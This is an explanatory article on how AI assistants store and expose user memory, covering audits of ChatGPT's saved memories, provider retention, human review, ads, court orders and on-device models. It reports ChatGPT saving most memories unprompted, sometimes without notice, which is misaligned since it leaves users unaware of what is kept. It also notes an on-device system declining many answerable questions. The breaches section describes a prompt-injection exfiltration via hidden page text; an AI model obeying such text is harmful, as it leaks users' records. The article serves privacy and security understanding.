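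Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude rewrote one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours. It now saves separate topics during the chat, which Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes as short files that users can open, edit or delete one at a time. Zaman and Hoque describe Claude's memory as relying mainly on material that users manage themselves, but this is out of date because Claude now saves topics without being asked.

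Claude differs from ChatGPT mainly in how it treats sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that, by default, Claude does not store information about topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can turn this storage on, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request.

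By default, the profile of the woman planning her dinners would leave out the warfarin. She would have to mention it each time she asked for a menu, or turn on the setting and let Anthropic store her health details. Anthropic gives the example of someone who might turn it on so that Claude takes a gluten allergy into account when suggesting recipes.

Google's Gemini likewise picks up details and preferences from past chats. *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, which announced the feature for all users in Canada, says that it is on by default there. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, Google relies on the user's consent for memory, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In November 2026, Google added an editable memory summary to Gemini, officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026)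 reports that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the country.

Profiles can also move between companies. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes how users can ask another assistant to summarise their preferences, then paste the summary into Gemini. Users can also upload their entire chat history from another provider. A ChatGPT user who does this gives Google a copy of what she told OpenAI, which still has the original.

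### What 80 people had in their saved memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analyses the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users recruited through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Each had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT actively for at least 90 days. Most lived in the United States or Europe, and 58 were men. The participants donated their histories after requesting them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. The researchers searched the files for the bio tool's confirmations and traced each one to its entry and the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of the participants, or about 32 entries each.

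A search of the user's message behind each entry for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget" found only 84 requests, so ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without being asked. A keyword search can miss a request such as "keep in mind that I don't eat meat", and it can also count "save money" as a request. But users would have started half of the entries only if the search had missed more than 900 requests. Users may still welcome an entry they didn't request. Someone who mentions that she is vegetarian while asking for a recipe, for example, may be glad not to have to repeat it.

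The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the entries, giving it the GDPR's definitions of personal data and of *special-category data*, which covers health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and a few other sensitive matters. It found personal data in 28% of entries and special-category data in 7%. Of the special-category entries, 61% concerned health. The shares are much higher when counted by person, because a single entry is enough to include someone. Among participants, 91% had personal data in their memories, 54% had special-category data and 35% had health information.

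These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers labelled a random 100 English entries, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% on average. This is weak support, because if 28% of entries hold personal data, someone who marked every entry "no" would be right for 72% of them. The 28% also depends on a narrow reading of the law. The GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, and ChatGPT stores each entry under somebody's account, so even a dislike of mushrooms would count. The model seems to have looked for details such as names, which appeared in 41% of the entries it marked, and facts about economic, social or cultural identity, which appeared in 40%.

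The researchers also looked for psychological content, meaning any reference to what a person wants, intends, feels, believes, knows or perceives, or to how they interpret non-literal language. GPT-4o found such content in 52% of entries, and its labels for this category agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. The 52% figure overstates how intimate the entries are, because 73% of the psychological entries concerned desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. Some entries are still very private. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

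### How accurate the entries were

On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history. The paper's summary gives this figure as the share of memories "directly grounded in user context", but it measures word overlap, not how many memories were true. A long history contains most common words anyway, and the comparison text also included ChatGPT's own earlier memories. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that had triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

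In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and judged how well the history supported it. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time. Some entries got low ratings only because the fact came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. In other cases, ChatGPT had inferred too much. For example, after one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it stored that the user liked Nirvana.

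That mistake is harmless, but the same kind of inference could cause harm. Suppose a man asks which foods to avoid on warfarin because he is cooking for his mother. If ChatGPT stores that he takes warfarin, the provider has a false medical record about him, and the menus ChatGPT later suggests to him will follow a restriction he doesn't need. He may not find out unless he checks what ChatGPT has stored.

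### Health information from four countries

Zaman and Hoque used a much larger collection. The project had recruited ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, another site for paid online work, and these users donated their complete histories in February 2026. After removing people who had written very little, Zaman and Hoque had 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users. Of these users, 766 had saved memories, with 7,051 entries in all. Each entry in this count corresponds to one conversation, so ChatGPT had saved something in about one conversation in 25.

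Zaman and Hoque's result on requests closely matches the earlier audit's. They searched for trigger words in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found a request to save information before 4.64% of entries. ChatGPT had saved the other 95% automatically. OpenAI has said since September 2024 that ChatGPT tells users when it updates its memory, but the notice did not always appear in Zaman and Hoque's trials.

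Llama-3.3-70B, an open model run offline, labelled each conversation and memory entry with a category of health information, if there was any, and a privacy risk from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). It found health disclosures in 21% of conversations and 41% of memory entries, which suggests that memory entries are about twice as likely to contain health information as the conversations they come from.

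The details don't support that reading. Of the 2,899 entries in the 41%, 62% fell into a category for age, gender or occupation, which under the instructions was meant only for details given as background to a medical question. Another 17% concerned habits such as diet, exercise and sleep. The model also gave 82% of all entries a risk score of 1, which on the researchers' scale means that the text contains no personal health data. At least 1,608 entries were therefore categorised as health disclosures despite being scored as containing no health data. Going by the scores, 18% of all entries contain health information, slightly less than the 21% of conversations that do.

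Zaman and Hoque also claim that memory "disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic traits". The first row of the table tests this with their risk scores, counting 4 and 5 as high risk. The other rows use their category counts as shares of everything the model read.

| Content | Share of all conversations | Share of all memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| High or extreme risk score | 3.62% | 3.63% |
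| Symptoms | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Stigmatised conditions (mental or reproductive health, HIV, drug use) | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Named clinics, hospitals or doctors | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Patient numbers and similar identifiers | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Memory has the same share of high-risk material as chats, measured by risk score. The categories give the claim some support, but mostly through clinics and identifiers, which are not diagnoses. Stigmatised conditions are hardly more common in memory than in chats, and their share of health disclosures falls from 8.13% in chats to 4.66% in memory. Symptoms are only about half as common in memory, either because OpenAI's training against saving health details had some effect or because the model tends to save lasting facts rather than passing ones. If that training had worked well, the high-risk share should be much lower in memory than in chats, but it is the same.

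Zaman and Hoque make a better argument about what happens to a disclosure once ChatGPT has stored it. ChatGPT can record a cough mentioned in one chat as a lasting fact about the user, and it can combine in one entry an age, an occupation and a diagnosis that were scattered over a conversation. Zaman and Hoque give examples, with identifying details replaced, but they did not measure how often this happens.

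The chats contain far more sensitive material than the memories. Zaman and Hoque's model rated 6,532 conversations as high risk, but only 256 memory entries. A user who finds nothing alarming in her saved memories has checked only a small part of what she has told ChatGPT. Since 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to use the rest of her history for personalisation.

Two people reviewed 200 cases and judged the model's labels right in 94% of them. But they could see the model's answers and reasons as they checked, and people tend to accept a plausible answer. In the earlier audit, the researchers chose their own labels first, which is a stricter test and probably explains part of the gap between 94% and 74%. Zaman and Hoque also instructed the model to assume that any symptom or drug belonged to the user unless the user said otherwise, so the man cooking for his mother could count as a patient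 here as well. The model may also have missed some identifying details, because software had masked names and places in the donated messages before the analysis.

### What the audits can say about memory today

Both audits examined saved memories, which are no longer the default in ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque note that, as far as they know, the files users can now export do not contain memory entries. Without those entries, researchers cannot repeat either audit on the new system by the same method. Both audits may also understate how much sensitive material ordinary users have stored, because participants agreed to share their whole chat history, and people with especially embarrassing chats had good reason to decline.

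An experiment in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* hints at what a system drawing on more chats might store. The researchers trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's choice of memories and had them write an entry for every question in a test set. GPT-4o found sensitive content in 32% to 35% of these entries, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's real entries. But the researchers had already removed most questions without personal information from the test set, which alone would raise the share. The number of entries matters more than the share, since a system that writes from every chat has many more chances to record an illness than one that saved something in one conversation out of 25.

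## What a provider receives, keeps and may use

ChatGPT's memory is one of several places where a provider can store what a user tells it. A single request for a week's dinner plan may be copied into the chat history, a security log, text for human reviewers and training data. OpenAI has separate rules for each, and different rules apply when a company pays to use the model in its own app.

### From the phone to the model

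Suppose the woman uses a meal-planning app that keeps her eight records on her phone, picks the first five and adds them to her question. Encryption protects this prompt only until it reaches the provider's server, as with any ordinary request. The answer is nearly as revealing as the prompt. A pharmacist who saw a vegetarian menu for three with the same portion of greens every day might well guess that someone in the household takes warfarin.

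The provider also receives information that isn't in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), last updated in August, the company collects the user's IP address, browser type and device identifiers, and the date and time of the request. It works out the user's general area from the IP address and gets a name, contact details and date of birth from the account. If she sends the prompt from home through her own ChatGPT account, removing Leeds from record 3 hides very little from OpenAI.

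When an app sends requests through its developer's server, the provider sees that server's address and the developer's account, and can learn who the user is only from the text of the requests. The developer still sees everything, and may rent other services that also need copies of the data. The table lists a plausible set of these services for a small company that stores its users' profiles online.

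| Who holds a copy | When it receives the text | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding service | When the app stores a record, and again at each question | All eight records and every question |
| Database host | From the first record onwards | All eight records, unless the developer encrypts them with a key the host lacks |
| App developer | At every step | Everything, including the answers |
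| Model provider | At each question | The question, the answer and records 1 to 5 |

The embedding service computes each vector from the full text of the record, so it receives the divorce and the phone number when the app stores them, even if no question ever retrieves them. Encoders are small compared with the models that write answers, so a developer can usually avoid sending the service this text by running the encoder on the phone.

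### What OpenAI keeps, product by product

The table gives OpenAI's defaults for the text of prompts and answers. The training defaults come from a help page on consumer data that OpenAI updated in October 2026. The retention periods come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), which also lists the products covered by a May 2025 court order to keep deleted chats.

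| Product | Training by default | How long OpenAI keeps the text | Under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| Temporary chat in a personal account | No | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) | No | Each user decides, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | The customer's administrators decide, then up to 30 days | No |
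| API, the interface for other companies' programs | No | Logs for 30 days; the developer controls any stored conversation | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | No | Not at all | No |

OpenAI makes exceptions for legal and security reasons to every period in the table but the last, where it has nothing to keep. Zero data retention requires a special agreement with OpenAI, so the developer of a dinner app has to arrange it before launch. The agreement covers only OpenAI and doesn't affect the developer's own logs or the database host's copies.

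Business accounts keep prompts out of training by default, but under the European policy their administrators may access what members type. If the woman plans her dinners through her employer's ChatGPT, and the same account has helped her with a covering letter, her employer may be able to read that she is looking for a new job (record 7), which would be worse for her than OpenAI reading it.

OpenAI is also more cautious about memory than about chat in some of these contracts. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer memory system is off by default. OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information when using it, because its patient data agreement does not cover the feature.

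### Abuse checks and training

OpenAI monitors what users submit to detect fraud, illegal activity and misuse of its products. If it bans an account, it may keep the content that led to the ban after the user has asked for deletion. Even with memory off, OpenAI allows itself limited use of a person's context in "rare, high-risk situations", separately from personalisation. The woman could conceivably trigger such a check by asking how much warfarin is dangerous, which is a normal question from a patient but looks rather different without the rest of her profile.

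OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Under its European policy, OpenAI also trains on content "if you provide feedback", so someone who has switched training off and then rates a menu may still be contributing that conversation.

Before it trains on a chat, OpenAI may remove identifying details and unlink the text from the user's account. This protects her from whoever sees the text later, but it also means she can no longer have the text deleted. OpenAI's promise to remove deleted data within 30 days does not cover content already separated from her account in this way. If she objects to training, she has to opt out before she types, because deleting the chat afterwards may be too late.

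### The people who read chats

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Some of the conversations contained sensitive material. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

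According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. A user who thinks about privacy one chat at a time will therefore misjudge what a reviewer can learn. The woman might be happy for a stranger to read her request for dinners, but the summary above it could draw on the chat in which she asked about changing her surname.

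OpenAI acknowledges that Privacy Filter, the model that strips personal details, can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. It would probably catch the phone number in record 8. A filter that looks for names and numbers is less likely to catch "filed for divorce in March", and removing the mention of warfarin would leave the reviewer unable to judge the menu.

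OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users about human readers, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared. According to the October version of OpenAI's page on consumer data, authorised staff and outside service providers may access content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. The page also advises people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed. Law360 reported that two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about human readers.

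Other providers also have people review chats. Anthropic confirmed that it removes account identifiers and then has people review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. In ChatGPT, switching off model improvement removes the fourth purpose but leaves the other three, so no setting guarantees that nobody will read a chat.

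### What deletion removes

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI stores saved memories separately, so deleting a chat does not delete a memory made from it. An entry about warfarin, for example, can remain until the user deletes it.

OpenAI may keep logs of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off "Reference chat history", which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, OpenAI schedules the information it learned from them for deletion within 30 days. OpenAI gives no fixed period for removing information from the newer memory summary after a user deletes the chat it came from. It says only that deletions and updates may not take effect immediately.

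To fully remove the information about warfarin, the woman would have to delete the saved memory, correct the summary, delete every chat that mentions the drug, including archived ones, and check her uploaded files and connected apps. Otherwise ChatGPT could pick it up again from a pharmacy reminder in her Gmail. If she turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may also create new memories from any remaining chats.

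### What advertisements use

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began a test in the United States. They appear below the answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Press accounts disagree about whether the user's profile affects which ads appear. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported at the end of August that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats is not yet used to choose ads. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* lists past chats and memory among the signals that are used.

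According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT always chooses ads using the current conversation and basic context such as general location and language. If personalised ads are on, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Turning personalisation off stops the use of other chats but doesn't remove the ads.

How personalised ads are turned on depends on the region. In the May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), they are "subject to your settings". In Europe, OpenAI relies on the user's consent, and its help page states that personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec writes that users must make a choice before personalised ads begin, which matches the European arrangement. The woman lives in Leeds, and the European policy covers the United Kingdom, so on the Free plan her memories should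 not affect the ads unless she agrees.

The current chat may contain much of her profile, even without her other chats. With personalised ads on, the signals include the current conversation "including personalized model responses". If the assistant has used memory to suggest a cheap vegetarian menu, the ad system can pick up both facts from the answer without using the memory.

OpenAI does not show ads in temporary chats or in conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. To exclude health conversations, its software first has to recognise them. A menu with one line about vitamin K is a borderline case, so a grocery ad beneath it would be unsurprising.

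Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not chats, memories, names or email addresses. They can also supply hints about the kinds of conversation in which an ad should appear. If someone clicks on an ad aimed at conversations about low-salt cooking, the advertiser can infer that she may have been discussing it. This reveals much less than the chat itself would, and it happens only because she clicks, but OpenAI's promises about what it sends to advertisers do not prevent it.

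Under both policies, OpenAI can also receive data from advertisers, such as a user's purchases, and in Europe it may use this data to make ads more relevant. To promote its own products on social networks and advertising platforms, OpenAI shares cookie identifiers, IP addresses and hashed email addresses with them. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address, so a platform that already knows the address can compute the code and find its own record of that person. The platform would then learn that she has signed up for ChatGPT, but not what she discusses with it.

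### When a court wants the chats

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training. The newspaper's lawyers wanted to see users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI told its users on 5 June. Later that month, the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to lift the order.

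The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. For about four and a half months, OpenAI's promise to delete within 30 days had not held for most of its customers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI is still preserving the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI describes what remains as limited data from April to September 2025 that only a small legal and security team can access. The period presumably starts in April because chats deleted that month were still within the 30-day window when the order arrived.

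The newspapers also demanded 1.4 billion consumer chats, and later 20 million sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the later demand in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). According to Law360, Wang held that OpenAI had not shown why existing court orders and its own "exhaustive de-identification" of the sample would not adequately protect users' privacy. By early December 2025 she had directed OpenAI to produce the logs.

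These 20 million chats were older than the preservation order, so they came from what OpenAI had routinely kept. The history that users had never thought to delete was a bigger exposure than the deleted chats some people worried about in 2025.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting logs. According to Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026), they also alleged that OpenAI had built an internal database of about 78 million anonymised chats before the lawsuit began, and that the 20-million sample arrived with so many redactions that the court called it unusable.

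As of 2 November 2026, the judge in the lawsuit had not ruled on summary judgment, which could settle the main questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

One commentator in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* warned against over-dramatising the newspapers' demand for chats, since they wanted to analyse the chats, not publish them. That is reasonable for this lawsuit, where the readers are lawyers and hired experts under court orders and nobody is looking for one woman's prescriptions. But if she were getting divorced, the other side might want exactly her chats, with her name on them, and OpenAI's policies allow it to disclose personal data when the law requires.

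How these legal demands affect a developer depends on which product in the table they use. The 2025 order covered ordinary API traffic, so the dinner app's prompts would have stayed on OpenAI's servers past their 30 days. It did not affect prompts sent under zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored them. The 20-million sample excluded business and API customers.

### Breaches and planted instructions

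Product faults can expose chats without any attacker. In March 2023, a bug showed the titles of some users' chats to unrelated users, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, according to The Decoder. A title such as "Vitamin K and warfarin" reveals the important part of the chat. Users also expose chats themselves. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes how a researcher found these conversations on the Internet Archive. They were there because people had used the chatbots' sharing features, possibly without realising that anyone could then read the chats.

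Personalisation exposes user records to *prompt injection*, a risk that ordinary databases do not have. Any web page or email that the assistant fetches enters the same prompt as the user's records, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. An outsider can exploit this by writing instructions into a page that the assistant is likely to read. For instance, a recipe site could contain white text on a white background that tells the assistant to add the user's records to the web address of an image. If the assistant then loads the image, the site's owner receives the records.

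Such an attack works only if the assistant can access private records, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Connected apps provide both private records and text from strangers, since anyone who knows the woman's email address can put text into her inbox. How much the attacker can get also depends on where the profile is. If the app has placed five records in the prompt and can fetch no others, the attacker can get at most those five, but if the assistant can search the whole memory, the attacker could get all eight.

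An ordinary web search can also disclose remembered details. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use them to write a better query, and gives location and dietary preferences in a restaurant search as its example. The query goes to a search company with its own privacy terms, so a user who asks only for "somewhere nice on Friday" may disclose to that company that she is vegetarian and lives in Leeds. A developer can reduce both risks by keeping medical records out of any request that lets the model browse, and by having the app ask the user before it sends a query that contains a record.

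### What the law requires

The GDPR puts most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For ChatGPT this is OpenAI. For the dinner app it will usually be the developer, with OpenAI processing text on the developer's behalf under contract. The developer therefore can't rely on OpenAI's privacy policy to meet its own legal obligations, and that policy does not apply to API traffic.

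*Data minimisation*, the duty to limit personal data to what the purpose requires, applies to retrieval. An app that sends all eight records with every question would find it hard to justify sending the phone number to plan a menu. Sending only the first five is easier to justify, and also splitting record 3 to leave out Leeds is easier still. The number $k$ of records to retrieve therefore affects compliance as well as quality.

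The warfarin record is special-category data, so it needs more care than the dislike of mushrooms. However, the table of legal bases in OpenAI's policy for Europe puts all prompts and uploads in one category, "User Content". OpenAI relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, on legitimate interests to improve its models, and on consent to show personalised ads. Users have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests.

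Removing names does not exempt a developer from data protection law. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided in *EDPS v SRB* that a controller has to inform people before it passes their data on, and that this duty is judged from the controller's own position. Constantin applies this to ChatGPT's reviewers, arguing that it doesn't matter whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt, because OpenAI knew when it collected the conversation. By the same reasoning, a developer who replaces the woman's name with a number before calling the model should still tell her where the text goes.

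Users can ask for a copy of their data and ask for it to be corrected or erased. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 access requests from users worldwide in 2024. OpenAI denied 534 of them and took less than 72 hours to respond on average. It completed 98% of deletion requests in whole or in part (739,248 of 751,976). These figures don't show how complete the answers were. Exports also seem to leave out memory entries, which users might most want to check.

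### The case for trusting the provider

Despite these exposures, eight records may well be safer with a large provider such as OpenAI than with a three-person start-up that has a misconfigured server. OpenAI has a professional security team, restricts access to people who need it, logs every access to user content and trains the staff involved. A start-up with a meal-planning app and a rented database probably has none of these protections. OpenAI's long resistance to the newspapers suing it also shows that it will spend money to keep chats out of other hands, although it had its own reasons to withhold evidence from them.

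ChatGPT users can turn off training, memory and personalised ads, and use temporary chats for sensitive questions. A company can get a contract under which OpenAI stores nothing. OpenAI has a commercial reason to honour such contracts, since large customers could sue or leave. In November 2025 it announced that it was developing encryption for ChatGPT messages that would make them inaccessible "even to OpenAI".

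Most of these protections are only rules about what OpenAI will do with text it can read, and the rules have exceptions and can change. ChatGPT had no advertisements before February 2026, and its privacy policy now covers purchase data from advertisers. If someone buys OpenAI or it goes bankrupt, personal data may pass to the successor. Zero data retention avoids much of this, because a new owner would inherit no prompts, but it is a contract for businesses. The woman has it only if her app's developer has arranged it, and she would find that hard to check.

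## Keeping the profile and the model on the user's device

A provider's rules on retention, training and human review apply only to text that reaches the provider. If the phone searches the profile, builds the prompt and writes the menu itself, the provider has nothing to keep or hand over to a court. But the phone then has to do work normally done in a data centre, on battery power and with only a few gigabytes of memory.

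### What has to run locally

The device needs an encoder to turn records and questions into vectors, an index to store the vectors and find the nearest ones, and a language model to write the answer. Searching is the easy part and works even inside a web browser. *MeMemo* (Wang, 2024) presents a JavaScript toolkit that stores and searches vectors there. In its demonstration app, RAG Playground, the user types a question, and the app finds the closest documents in the browser's database and adds them to a prompt. If the woman planning her dinners used such a page, and the encoder also ran in the browser, her eight records would leave her laptop only if the page sent the completed prompt to a hosted model.

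MeMemo searches with HNSW, a method that links each vector to some of its near neighbours. The search starts at one vector, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and stops when no neighbour is closer. It can miss the best match, but it avoids comparing the question with every vector. A personal profile is usually too small to need HNSW. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the device and compares each question with all 63,650 passages in its collection. Encoding the question and searching together take about 1.7 seconds. At that rate, a search through 200 records would take about five milliseconds.

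### A memory budget

The language model takes up most of the memory. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which occupy 2 bytes each. To fit a model on a phone, they round each weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits, or half a byte. This rounding, called *quantisation*, makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 3 billion weights then takes up 1.5 GB.

The model also needs working memory for the conversation. For every token it reads, each layer computes a *key* and a *value*, lists of numbers that the model uses to refer back to that token later. Keeping them in a cache saves computing them again for every new word. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives the size of the cache in bytes as

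$$M = 2 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot d \cdot b \cdot T$$

The 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values in each layer), $d$ the length of each key or value vector in a head, $b$ the number of bytes per number and $T$ the number of tokens.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of Mistral models, the smallest of which has 3 billion parameters, 26 layers and 8 key-value heads. If each head has 128 numbers, as in the older Mistral 7B, and each number takes 2 bytes, the keys and values for one token take 2 × 26 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 106,496 bytes. A context of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, then needs 0.44 GB. If each head instead has 96 numbers, which is the model's width divided by its 32 query heads, the same context would need 0.33 GB. The table also includes an encoder with 300 million parameters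 at 16 bits and a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 200 records.

| Part | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3 billion × 0.5 bytes | 1.50 GB |
| Cache for 4,096 tokens | 4,096 × 106,496 bytes | 0.44 GB |
| Encoder | 300 million × 2 bytes | 0.60 GB |
| Vectors for 200 records | 200 × 1,024 × 4 bytes | 0.001 GB |
| Total | | 2.54 GB |

In practice, the total is higher. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) reports that the same Ministral model takes just under 3 GB to load at 4 bits, not counting any cache. Part of the difference probably comes from software that leaves some weights at 16 bits. The model's vocabulary table alone has 131,000 rows of 3,072 numbers, which take 0.8 GB at that precision.

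A complete assistant needs more memory. In *SmartRAG*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an entire retrieval system on two phones with 16 GB of memory each. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, stored at about 6 bits per parameter, has roughly 1.3 GB of weights, but the system used 4.1 to 4.2 GB while answering questions. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it used 6.5 to 6.8 GB. A developer should therefore treat 2.54 GB as a minimum.

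The cache grows with the length of the prompt, so a local assistant can't simply read the whole profile. *Ministral 3* lists a context of up to 256,000 tokens for the small model, but filling it would take about 27 GB. That is already much less per token than LLaMA 7B, an early open model, which needed 2.1 GB for 4,096 tokens because each of its heads kept its own keys and values. Later models share them between heads. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose last 37.5% of layers also reuse keys and values from earlier layers, which cuts both the cache and the wait for the first word by about 37.5%.

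### Which models phones and laptops run in late 2026

Flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). On Android, the phone maker usually supplies the model as part of the system. The Android Developers Blog (2026) counted over 140 million devices with some version of Google's Gemini Nano in April. According to the blog, the new version, Gemini Nano 4, is up to four times faster than the previous one and uses up to 60% less battery. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) lists two sizes, Fast and Full, and Fast runs three times as quickly as Full.

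Few people have a phone that runs the new version. At the end of August, Google listed seven supported phones, all from the Pixel 11 series or Samsung's latest foldables, according to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026). 9to5Google reports that Google's newest assistant features also require at least 12 GB of memory and a flagship chip. If the woman has a mid-range phone with 6 GB of memory, Jiang and colleagues' smaller system would use more than two thirds of that memory.

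Apple's standard on-device model has 3 billion parameters, but its best devices can run one with 20 billion. They keep the larger model in flash storage, which is plentiful but slow, and load only 1 to 4 billion parameters into memory for a given request. Other models of this *sparse* kind select different weights for every token, and flash is too slow for that. Apple's model selects weights once for the prompt and changes them only occasionally while it writes. The most demanding requests, such as those involving complex reasoning, still go to larger models on servers, so an Apple user can't assume that a request stayed on the device.

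Laptops have more memory. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) covers models run with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. One of them has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 4.2 billion for each token, so it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 4-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 10.5 GB, which fits on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

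### How long the user waits

Cheng and Lai (2026), in *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU*, measured a complete system on a Dell XPS 13 laptop. The system searched by keyword and by vector, re-ranked the results with a separate small model, and passed up to seven passages to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They ran 120 factual questions on each of three parts of the same chip, including the neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built for the arithmetic that such models need.

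| Average per question | NPU | Main processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait while the model reads the prompt | 1.3 s | 24.8 s | 42.2 s |
| Writing speed, tokens per second | 14.2 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Total time | 9.5 s | 38.0 s | 63.6 s |
| Energy | 315 J | 1,251 J | 2,051 J |

The assistant is fast enough for conversation on the NPU. Developers whose software can't use the NPU get a far slower assistant on the same laptop. The graphics processor, often the natural choice for AI work, was the slowest of the three processors. The answers were about equally good on all three.

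The NPU's software, however, fixes the context length in advance, here at 4,096 tokens. Cheng and Lai also tried 120 terse questions about company filings, where the main processor could take in longer passages. The main processor gave a substantive answer to 44.2% of them and the NPU to 9.2%. Cheng and Lai count the refusals as proper caution, but a user would notice that the main processor answered almost five times as often.

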